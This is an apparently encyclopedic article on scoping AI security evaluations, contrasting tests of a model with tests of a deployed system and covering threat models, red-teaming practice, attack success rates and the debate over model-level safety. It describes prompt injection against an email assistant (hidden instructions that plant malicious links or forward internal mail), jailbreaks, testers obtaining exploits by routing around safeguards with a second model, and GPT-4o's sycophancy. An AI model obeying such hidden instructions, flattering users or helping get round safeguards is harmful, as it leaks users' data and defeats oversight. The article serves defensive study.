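# Scoping security evaluations of AI: testing the model and testing the deployed system

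## Models, deployed systems and what a security evaluation is

A security evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) tests how well an AI product resists people who want to misuse it or turn it against its users. Testers act as attackers, within agreed limits and for an agreed time, and record which attacks succeeded. Developers run these tests before a release and also hire outside firms to run them. The results are easy to misread because "the AI" in "we tested the AI" can mean either the model or the deployed system, which are rather different.

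The model is the trained network itself, which turns an input into an output. The deployed system is the model plus everything around it in use: its instructions, filters, tools, permissions and data, the computers that host it, and the people who run and use it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product built around it. The same weakness looks different at each level. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on that model might invent a refund policy, and an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering) might pay out the wrong refund.

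Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, also distinguishes between models and deployed systems. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products, including both models hosted on a cloud server and applications that contain a model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that an attack that works on a model alone may not work on the finished product. They add that testers who ignore the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will probably miss weaknesses that a real attacker could use. How to divide effort between testing the model and testing the system is disputed.

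### One model, two products

Two products that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026 illustrate the difference between a model and a deployed system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, or a monitor. Organisations with legitimate work in those two fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

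Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the cybersecurity safeguard. A probe, a small detector, checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second language model for examination. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. The arrangement for the current version is similar. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 for flagged biology questions. Developers who connect to Fable through the API, the interface for other software, have to set up the fallback themselves.

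So a person who asks Fable a hacking question may well get an answer from a different model, which greatly affects what a test result means. In one test of the 5.1 pair, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, a set of known crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The task was to turn them into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5.1 on tests of this kind. The safeguards fired so consistently that Fable's performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

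The 98% figure does not describe Fable, but it indicates what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards. Likewise, Fable's blocked requests reveal little about Mythos or about Claude Security, a third product, which scans code for flaws and also runs on Mythos 5.1. The products' results are easy to confuse. In the benchmark table on the Fable 5.2 product page, the cybersecurity scores in the "Fable 5.2" column belong to Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic labels them as Mythos scores. On a set of scientific research tasks, the page gives almost the same score for both products, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

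Besides filters, most products add a system prompt to the model, a block of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. To measure the system prompt's effect, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. It ran the test once through the API with no system prompt and once on claude.ai, its consumer website, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt. The extra production safeguards were off both times.

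| | Harmless responses, API without system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate fell from about 5.3% to about 0.5%, an elevenfold drop, with the model unchanged. The ranking also changed. Someone choosing between the two models from the first column would have picked Opus 5, which did worse on the website. The system prompt had a small downside, since Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on claude.ai and none through the API. It also didn't help in longer conversations about elections, where the score was 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a gap well within the margin of error.

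A company can also change the product by changing a safeguard. Fable 5 went offline for a time in 2026 after a jailbreak came to light that was serious enough to prompt US export controls. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a filter trained to recognise a category of request, which blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". If the classifier was all that changed, a test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after the fix.

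Product names are a poor guide to which configuration was tested. In Anthropic's card for the 5.1 pair, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with safeguards off in the hacking tests, and the model without a system prompt in parts of the harmful-request tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for the newer pair, uses "Mythos" for both products by default and "Fable" only where the difference matters. These conventions are reasonable, but readers have to look up the configuration each time to know what a score applies to.

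### An assistant that reads email

Fable and Mythos differ in a few layers, but most products have more layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email, which is simple enough to follow from end to end.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The software puts the standing instructions (what the assistant is for, what it must not do) ahead of the request and sends both to the model. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to a tool, a piece of ordinary software that fetches the messages. Permissions set by the operator or the user determine which mailbox the tool can open, and whether the assistant can send and delete mail as well as read it. The tool returns the messages, perhaps through a filter that looks for suspicious content, and the software adds them to the same stretch of text as the instructions.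 The model writes a summary from that text. Another filter may check the summary, for instance for dangerous links, before the user reads and acts on it.

That gives seven parts: the model, the standing instructions, the access to the mailbox, the tools, the filters, the permissions and the user. The user is included because the attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe depends on one. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction. The model follows the instruction and puts a malicious link in the summary. If the user clicks the link, it might steal data or install harmful software.

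This is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. It works because language models receive both their operator's instructions and the data they are supposed to process as text, and often fail to tell the two apart. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection and has asked for something ordinary. This distinguishes it from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, although people sometimes group the two together.

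Anthropic describes a version of the same example in which the assistant can forward mail as well as read it. The hidden text now contains an instruction to send a month of internal messages to an outside address, and nobody has to click on anything. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every assistant that summarises it. Anthropic concludes that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

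Both versions could use the same model, with the same tendency to follow hidden instructions. The result is a month of leaked mail in one and a bad link in a summary in the other because only the first has permission to send mail. Without that permission, an assistant cannot forward mail, whatever text the model produces. Testing the model would reveal the tendency, but evaluators would need to examine the system to know what the tendency could lead to.

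### Security, safety and red teaming

The email assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, it might misread a name and forward a private message to the wrong colleague. This is a safety failure, where safety means avoiding harm in general. Security means withstanding an adversary, so it would be a security failure if the assistant forwarded the same message because of an instruction in a stranger's email.

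Accidental errors and attacks may cause the same harm, but they require different tests. A good sample of ordinary requests gives a fair estimate of how often to expect accidental errors. An attacker searches for one input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly, so a system that rarely makes errors in ordinary use can still be easy to attack.

Red teaming is the usual name for testing by people or programs that act as attackers, and the term has done a fair amount to blur the line between safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces its popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers took it from them. Its meaning narrowed along the way. At a public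 red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. One challenge was to get a model to reveal a (fake) credit card number, which resembles a security breach. Another was to get it to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, which is closer to a quality check.

CSET objects that this kind of red teaming consists almost entirely of typing prompts, and so tests safety more than security. It leaves out theft of the model itself, theft of data through a connected plug-in, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants to change the model's behaviour when a certain word appears. It also leaves out every AI system that doesn't take text. CSET concludes that a "red-teamed" model is not necessarily both safe and secure, which seems right, because companies use the word for very different activities.

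Careful practitioners draw the boundary between security and safety in different places. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify cases by the kind of damage, counting stolen data and passwords as security impacts and illegal or hateful content as safety impacts. In one of their cases, a hostile user tricks a model that reads images into producing illegal content. They classify this as a safety case because of the output, but someone who classifies cases by whether there was an adversary would call it a security failure. Either scheme is workable, but a company's claim to have done "security testing" can mislead readers who have the other scheme in mind.

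### What an evaluation has to specify

Whatever the label, a result means little until the evaluator has answered a few basic questions, starting with what exactly was tested. For the email assistant, it could be the model in a test rig that feeds it made-up messages, or the finished product with its filters on and its real permissions in place. As the Fable 5.1 figures show, adding a system prompt alone can change the outcome.

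The result of a security test also depends on whom the test was against. A threat model describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and what harm would follow. For the assistant, resistance to a stranger who can only send an email is weak evidence of resistance to a user with an account and plenty of time, and vice versa. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate harmless users, because some failures happen without an attacker.

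The remaining questions are how long the attackers tried and what counts as a pass, and one of the outside tests of Fable 5.1 illustrates both. Anthropic reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours, trying to get past the safeguards and obtain working exploits for publicly known flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across many harmful tasks) and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A larger or more patient team might have done better.

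The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged that in every case Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that its policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of weakness. In four of the 11, however, the testers ended up with a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 therefore passed all 11 cases if passing means giving no forbidden answer, but failed four if it means that nobody ended up with a working exploit.

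## Deciding which attackers and harms to test for

Nobody can test an AI product against every attack, so evaluators first have to choose which attackers and harms to test for, and they record that choice in a threat model. CSET compares this to a bank hiring a team to try to break into its vault. If the bank worries most about burglars breaking in, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone persuading an employee to open the vault, personnel files would be more useful, and lockpicks might only make the staff suspicious. If the bank equips the team for the wrong kind of attack, the team could fail to open the vault and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

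According to CSET, the threat model determines both which attacks are "fair game" and how to judge the outcome. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send email, with attackers who know something about the system and want the company's private data. Another example is a general chatbot with some legal knowledge, with ordinary users who may take its advice into court. An invented court ruling is a failure to look for in the chatbot, but it doesn't count as one in a test of whether the office assistant leaks data.

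The choice of testing software can also determine the threat model, sometimes without anyone noticing. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and concluded that each one has assumptions about the threat built into its design. For example, a tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing out secrets can't fully represent the risk that the same assistant damages the company's computer systems on its own, because that risk involves no attacker and a different harm. Evaluators who pick a convenient tool first and write the threat model afterwards may well write one that just restates the tool's assumptions.

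### The five parts of Microsoft's scheme

Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper on testing 100 products sets out the scheme Microsoft's AI Red Team uses to describe its operations. It has five parts: system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness, and impact. The scammer who gets a malicious link into the email assistant's summary is a convenient example.

The system is whatever the team is testing, from a bare model to a finished application. Here it is the email assistant, including the tool that fetches the messages. The actor is the person the testers imitate. Here that is the scammer, but an actor can also be a harmless user.

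Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, such as gathering information about the target. Techniques are the methods for carrying out a stage, such as a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The full scheme also includes procedures, the exact steps for repeating an attack. Where possible, the team takes its labels from ATT&CK and ATLAS, public catalogues of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

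The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, here the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. The impact is the harm that follows, such as a stolen password. Distinguishing the two helps developers, who need to know the weakness to fix it and the impact to decide how urgent the fix is.

Although impact comes last in the scheme, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start there, by identifying harms that could plausibly happen in the real world, and then to trace how an attacker could cause each one. Testers who start from a favourite attack learn whether it works, but the result may not matter to anyone. Starting from a harm like confidential mail reaching an outsider makes them consider every way the mail can leave the company, including ways that don't involve the model, such as a stolen password.

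Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest anticipating harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help a novelist with a plot or summarise patients' records for a hospital, where a failure could do far more harm.

### Tests that a weaker model doesn't need

Testers can also rule out some tests by considering what the system can do. Large models can often read encoded text that small models can't, so an attacker might get a harmful request past a large model by encoding it. Microsoft's team calls small models "capability constrained" in this respect and thinks testing them with encoded requests is probably a waste of resources. Similarly, testers may not need to check whether a model with only a rudimentary knowledge of chemistry would help make chemical weapons.

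More capable models can have new weaknesses. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of language models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions. This makes them more useful, but it may also make them easier to jailbreak, since a jailbreak is a kind of instruction.

Evaluators should apply these exemptions narrowly. A model that can't decode a disguised request may still follow a plain English instruction in an email, and that could be enough to cause a leak if the assistant can send mail. A model that lacks chemistry knowledge may be able to find it with a search tool. An exemption also lapses when the company switches to a more capable model, which happens often, so evaluators should record which tests they skipped and for which model.

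### The email assistant's threat model

Suppose that the assistant can read and send email and open some of the company's private files. Three people who could bring about harm are a stranger who sends an email, an employee with bad intentions and an employee who isn't paying attention. Microsoft's scheme gives something like this:

| Actor | What they can reach | Technique | Weakness | Possible impact |
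|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | The inbox, by sending a message | Prompt injection | The model treats text in an email as instructions | Private mail goes to a stranger, or the summary contains a malicious link |
| Malicious user | The assistant itself, and every file it can open | Jailbreak | The model complies with forbidden requests, or the assistant has wider access than the user | The user obtains colleagues' confidential data, or sends scam emails in the company's name |
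| Careless user | The same as the malicious user | None | The assistant acts on a vague request without checking | A private message goes to the wrong colleague |

The rows need different tests and safeguards. A filter on incoming mail might stop the outside sender, but it would not stop an employee who types a request directly. A confirmation step before sending would help the careless user and might expose the outside sender's attack, but a malicious user would approve the message.

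Tests should also cover careless users, who aren't attacking anything. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI applications tells teams to include accidental misuse. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) give similar advice about workplace products in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They want some testers to behave like ordinary office staff and others like an intruder who has logged in.

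Each row still covers a wide range of people. An "outside sender" could be a spammer writing to thousands of companies or an intelligence service targeting one executive. Wang and colleagues list questions that narrow this down, such as how many attackers there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face and whether they can keep trying. The answers affect which attacks are realistic. If the company hosts the model, it can ban users and fix flaws, so Wang and colleagues think testers should assume a limited number of attempts. If attackers can download the model, testers should assume the attackers can retrain it, which is usually enough to remove its tendency to refuse.

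*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes standard specifications for red teams that imitate attackers at several levels, from persistent criminal or activist groups to well-resourced states. Each level would have its own team, resources and permissions. To imitate the strongest states, testers would get an insider's credentials and detailed knowledge of the system. That would be excessive for most email assistants, but a company that advertises its assistant as secure should at least state which level of attacker its testers imitated.

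### Success rates without a threat model

Published research on AI red teaming often skips this work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams commonly attack only the model, overlook easier routes to the same end, and imagine threats without checking them against what real attackers do. It also relays criticism of jailbreak research in particular, which critics say leaves the threat model implicit and neglects other ways of getting the forbidden content, such as a web search. Critics also say this research puts small gains in the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, ahead of real-world effects.

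Part of the evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported the early stages in which a cybersecurity team plans the work with its client, scans the target and analyses its vulnerabilities. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. The review shows what researchers publish, which may differ from what companies do. Microsoft's scheme suggests that at least one company's red team does think about threats in a structured way.

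An attack success rate alone is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tester who makes one jailbreak attempt, succeeds and stops, which gives a success rate of 100%. If the tester also makes 99 attempts that fail, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable as before.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what evaluators need to specify before they compare two success rates. They define a threat model for jailbreaking as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*):

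- *s* is the success criterion. It gives a response the value 1 if it counts as undesirable behaviour for that request, and 0 if it doesn't.
- *D* is a distribution over harmful requests, meaning which requests are of interest and how much weight each gets.
- *C* is the set of conditions, including the attackers' resources and what they know.

An attack success rate therefore estimates a probability that depends on all three. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched rates to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. For the email assistant, one team might count every summary in which the model obeyed a hidden instruction, while another counts only cases in which private mail reached the attacker. The second team would probably report a lower rate for the same product, and more testing would not make the two figures comparable.

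Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams borrow from cybersecurity by writing down a specific threat model and sticking to it. Teams should build profiles of attackers from intelligence about real attacks and from the product's records, and test first for weaknesses that could cause serious harm and are likely to be exploited. Some people object that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that cybersecurity's methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the AI or the software around it.

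This reply seems right for the email assistant, where a thief could exploit either the model or a badly protected mail server. It is weaker for harms like a chatbot worsening a user's mental health, because there may be no attacker to profile. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such harms go beyond what cybersecurity teams usually deal with.

### Testing against a product's own rules

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, also propose that testers give tests against a product's safety specification priority over tests against abstract ethical principles. The specification describes how the product should behave, and testers try to make the product violate it. Their main reason is that no single definition of harmful output suits every product. A writing aid for novelists may need to produce scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. Each test should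 have a specific goal and a clear measure of whether the tester reached it. When a product has no suitable specification, researchers should infer a plausible one from the developer's stated goals or from common industry practice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats red teaming as a way of checking whether a system meets its specification. For the email assistant, the specification might forbid sending stored mail to anyone the user hasn't approved, which is much easier to test than "the assistant should protect privacy".

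Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, built tests of this kind around ten open-source applications, including an email agent called Inbox Zero. Each test starts from a security policy and specifies the attacker's objective, what the attacker can reach, and an independent check of whether the attack succeeded. In the Inbox Zero tests, the attacker uses incoming emails to try to make the agent leak private information from its stored knowledge, leak secrets from past mail, or send phishing emails.

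Zhou and colleagues check independently for evidence that protected information reached someone unauthorised, because an agent may claim to have disclosed something when it hasn't. If the software that generates the attacks doesn't produce a violation, they conclude only that it didn't demonstrate one under those conditions, since a better attacker might have.

A specification makes a result easier to interpret, but the developer usually writes it, and a developer that forbids very little will pass easily. Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection, granting that testing against each product's policy may not capture the risks of AI to society as a whole. Studying those risks would require a general standard of harm, and people would disagree about what belongs in it. Wang and colleagues also ask testers to look for harms outside the specification, because nobody can write rules for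 threats that don't exist yet.

### Harms that nobody listed

A tight threat model, like a specification, leaves out whatever its writers didn't foresee. After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET described red teaming as based on predictions about a model's effects on the world. These predictions influence whom a company recruits as testers, which scenarios it gives them and what it does with the results, so testers can finish the exercise without finding a risk that the predictions left out.

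This happened to OpenAI in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI later wrote that its evaluations before the launch had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch tracked it. Some expert testers, using the model freely, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no measurement to back them up. Although nobody was attacking GPT-4o, a security team could overlook a new kind of attack in the same way.

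Lists of threats also go out of date. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes it as "largely forward-looking" and based on interviews, threat modelling and some early experience. The team revised it after a year of red teaming.

Even the wording of the testers' instructions can affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name a harm broadly (such as "physical harm"), more narrowly, or as one specific case. They gave the resulting 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. The attack success rates were:

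| Type of harm | Broad instructions | Narrower instructions | One specific case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More specific instructions led to fewer successes for harm to autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger can trigger refusals in a model with strong safeguards, while a vaguer instruction lets the attacker find a harm with weaker safeguards. The type of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, a little less than the 1.31 for the choice of model.

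They conclude that coverage is "a design decision" and that an exercise can't rule out harms testers weren't asked to look for. This is surely true, but it follows more from logic than from the experiment, which measured how often attacks worked, not how many different harms they uncovered. The attackers were also AI models, and people might react differently to the same instructions. Three of the researchers, including Feffer and Sinha, also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so they presumably think it consistent to insist on an explicit threat model and worry about what it excludes.

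CSET suggests several ways to catch what the threat model leaves out. A company can run a beta test, releasing the product to a small group of users first and watching how they behave. It can open some of its red teaming to the public. It can also narrowly specify what the model may do, instead of listing what it mustn't, and have testers look for any departure. If the email assistant may only read the user's inbox and write summaries, then deleting a calendar entry counts as a failure even though nobody thought to forbid it.

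The choice of attackers and harms also depends on who does the testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes how testers' disciplines and values shape their work, and notes that people in the field usually picture a threat as a malicious person or an unexpected query. Security engineers with that picture would probably think of the outside sender quickly but might never consider the careless user. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which separates "macro-level" testing of the system from "micro-level" testing of the model, calls for teams with a mix of skills that can look for social risks as well as technical flaws. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. For the email assistant, adding an office manager who knows how staff really handle confidential mail might be enough.

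## Choosing between testing the model, the system or both

Once evaluators know which attackers and harms matter, they have to decide whether to attack the model, the deployed system or both. The choice depends partly on whether a model by itself can be safe or unsafe, which is disputed. If it can't, even a very thorough test of the model alone will reveal little about safety.

### The case against model safety

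Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer AI safety questions by looking at the model alone, because the harm depends on where and how people use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a scammer's email tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email itself is an ordinary message, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is whatever the link leads to, which the model is never shown. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails, which would also prevent people from using it for honest marketing emails.

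Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of the questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general. Similarly, a model that refused to write anything false could still aid disinformation by accurately summarising news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the impact of false content.

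Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but they regard the model's lack of context about a user's purpose as a more fundamental problem. Without that context, a model will help some attackers and refuse some innocent people. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have been improving for decades.

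Narayanan and Kapoor would use red teaming as an early warning of what attackers can newly do, such as automating a whole cyberattack from gathering information to hiding the traces. They see no point in using it to find out whether someone can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes". They would also have outsiders lead it, because developers have less incentive to do this kind of testing. A developer that catches its model producing dangerous text can train the model to stop, and avoid bad press. But if it uses the model to build the best hacking tool it can, and the tool works, it may have no fix and would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

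Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, though. They count prompt injection as a different kind of failure and think their reasoning applies less strongly to such failures. This is a large exception for a security evaluation. When a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction, the model's input includes the relevant text, and whether the model follows the instruction depends largely on the model itself.

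### When safety does belong to the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its surroundings. Choosing between them takes skill, and Cullen sees blanket statements that rule out either level as unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly support this modest claim. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make a model refuse all nudity, because that inconveniences users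 much less than refusing all emails. So where a safeguard belongs depends on how many innocent requests it would block as well as on the information available to the model. This is closer to Cullen's position than the title of their essay suggests.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "safe". A model can be safe because it refuses to do something or because it is unable to. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are mostly about refusals, which depend on context much more than ability does. A model's ability to turn a software flaw into a working exploit doesn't depend on the intentions of the person asking, and evaluators can test it without knowing who that person is. The early warnings that Narayanan and Kapoor want from red teaming also come from tests of ability.

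### What a capability score measures

Strictly speaking, even a test of a model's abilities tests more than the model. A language model turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. To get an answer from it, a tester has to write a prompt and choose how to pick words from those probabilities, and may also add tools.

Suppose the same model sits a maths exam three times. The first time it has to answer immediately, the second time it can reason step by step, and the third time it also has a calculator. It will probably get three different scores. Developers usually publish something close to the best score they can get, after adjusting the prompt or generating several answers and selecting one. A reported score is therefore roughly a maximum:

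*R*(*m*) ≈ max *f*(*x*), over all *x* in *S*(*m*)

Here *m* is the model, *S*(*m*) is the set of systems someone could build on it, *f*(*x*) is the score of one such system *x*, and *R*(*m*) is the score the developer reports for the model.

The formula is a reason for buyers to expect less than the advertised score, because their product is just one member of *S*(*m*) and may not be the best one. Anyone worried about attackers has reason to expect more, because testers can try only some of the systems in *S*(*m*), and the best one they try may fall short of the best in the whole set. A test that finds a dangerous ability shows that at least one system has it, but if a test finds nothing, a more skilful attacker might still build a system that does better.

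The same reasoning answers the common complaint that a model misbehaved in a test only because the testers' prompt pushed it to. A model does nothing without a prompt, and an attacker can write a pushy prompt too. The test shows that at least one system behaves this way, but not that the behaviour is common in ordinary products. Evaluators sometimes confuse these two claims.

Now let *f* measure harm instead of exam marks. The maximum of *f* over *S*(*m*) is an upper limit on the harm from every product in the set, including products that nobody has built yet. The main advantage of worst-case testing at the model level is that it aims to find this limit, which a test of one product can't provide for the others. But if testers miss the maximum, their estimate of the limit will be too low. Even the true limit can be far above the harm that a tightly restricted product could cause.

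The threat model determines which systems belong in *S*(*m*). Maths exams for models often exclude calculators to measure the model's own arithmetic, but security testers can't exclude anything that a real attacker could add. For instance, the four working exploits from the outside test of Fable 5.1 depended on a second model, so a test of Fable 5.1 by itself would have missed them.

### Three ways to release a model

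The dispute looks different for different kinds of release, because they give attackers different sets of systems to choose from.

The set is largest when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, or retrain it until it stops refusing. A test of the developer's own filtered product would reveal very little about what these people could do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if safety isn't primarily a model property, publishing the weights may not affect it much. They recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. With a larger group of researchers, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The cybersecurity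 finding is from early 2024 or before, long before Mythos 5.1's success with the Firefox crashes, so it would be unwise to apply it to current models.

Cullen's position seems stronger here. The developer can't control the systems other people build, and can only change the model or decide not to release it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. A company that hosts its model can review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, and identify a malicious user afterwards, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model. A developer that publishes the weights can't review how people use their own copies, and can't recall those copies. Evaluators should therefore test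 what the model can do before release, and give little credit for its refusals.

When a developer keeps the weights and sells access to many companies, attackers can only build attacks that the interface allows. The developer can't practically test every product, since customers keep launching new ones and may connect tools it has never heard of. Testing the model helps every customer at once, because if the model often obeys hidden instructions, every product built on it inherits that tendency. But the developer doesn't know whether a customer is serving novelists or children, or what a particular assistant has permission to delete. Neither the developer nor the customer can do the other's testing, and both sides of the dispute are partly right.

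Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for a narrow product. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay by an engineer, describes an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The app can't pass on any information about weapons that its model contains, so testing the model for dangerous knowledge would be a waste of time unless someone might steal the model.

The essay also points out that the stakes depend on the application, and misidentifying a bratwurst doesn't injure anyone. If a similar app classified faces to control a locked door, it would still have only two possible outputs, "open" and "keep shut", but a wrong "open" could let an intruder in. The evaluators would need to know how easily a manipulated picture could make the model give the wrong output, which they could measure quite well without the door.

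### Testing across the life of a system

Majumdar and colleagues, in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, propose testing at both levels and using each to inform the other. In their micro-level red teaming, testers look for the limits of the model's abilities, generate unusual cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and try to find its inherent risks before they appear in use. For methods, Majumdar and colleagues rely on an interview study by Inie and colleagues that sorted testers' practices into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

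Their macro-level red teaming concerns the whole system, and it covers more than a system-level evaluation as defined here, because it begins before there is anything to attack. It has seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the email assistant, they might work like this:

- At inception, the team asks whether the company needs AI for this task, and what the assistant must never do.
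- During design, it looks at how the parts could interact badly, and how staff might come to rely on the summaries too much.
- At the data stage, it examines who can read the stored mail and whether an attacker could tamper with any training data.
- During development, it looks for compromised software from suppliers.
- At deployment, it checks what happens when an update fails, and whether real users behave as the designers assumed.
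- During maintenance, it checks whether monitoring would notice a gradual change in behaviour, or whether staff get so many false alarms that they ignore a real one.
- At retirement, it finds out what happens to old logs and backups, which may still contain private mail.

Testing the finished assistant would miss several of these problems. For example, if the assistant never needed permission to send mail, the easiest time to notice is at inception. Retirement is also easy to forget because there is no longer a product to attack.

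Majumdar and colleagues want the macro-level and micro-level teams to share their findings with each other. If the macro-level team learns that the assistant will read mail from strangers, the micro-level team should prioritise testing how the model handles hidden instructions. If the micro-level team finds that the model follows them, the macro-level team should reconsider the assistant's permissions. Majumdar and colleagues also propose a shared reporting system in which organisations subscribe to alerts about the models they use, because a flaw in one model may affect other companies' products.

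Majumdar and colleagues propose the scheme but present no trial in which it found more problems than ordinary testing did. They admit that it would be hard to coordinate, that much of the software it needs has yet to be developed, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. A small company would probably have to pick a few of the stages. Still, the scheme is useful because it counters the habit of leaving testing until the product is nearly finished.

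### Which test answers which question

Together, these arguments suggest a division of work for five common security questions:

| Question | What a test of the model can show | What a test of the deployed system can show |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge: could it help someone do serious harm? | What the model can do with safeguards off | How much of that a user can reach through the safeguards |
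| Resistance to injection: does it obey instructions hidden in what it reads? | How often the model obeys | Whether obeying leads to harm, given the filters and permissions |
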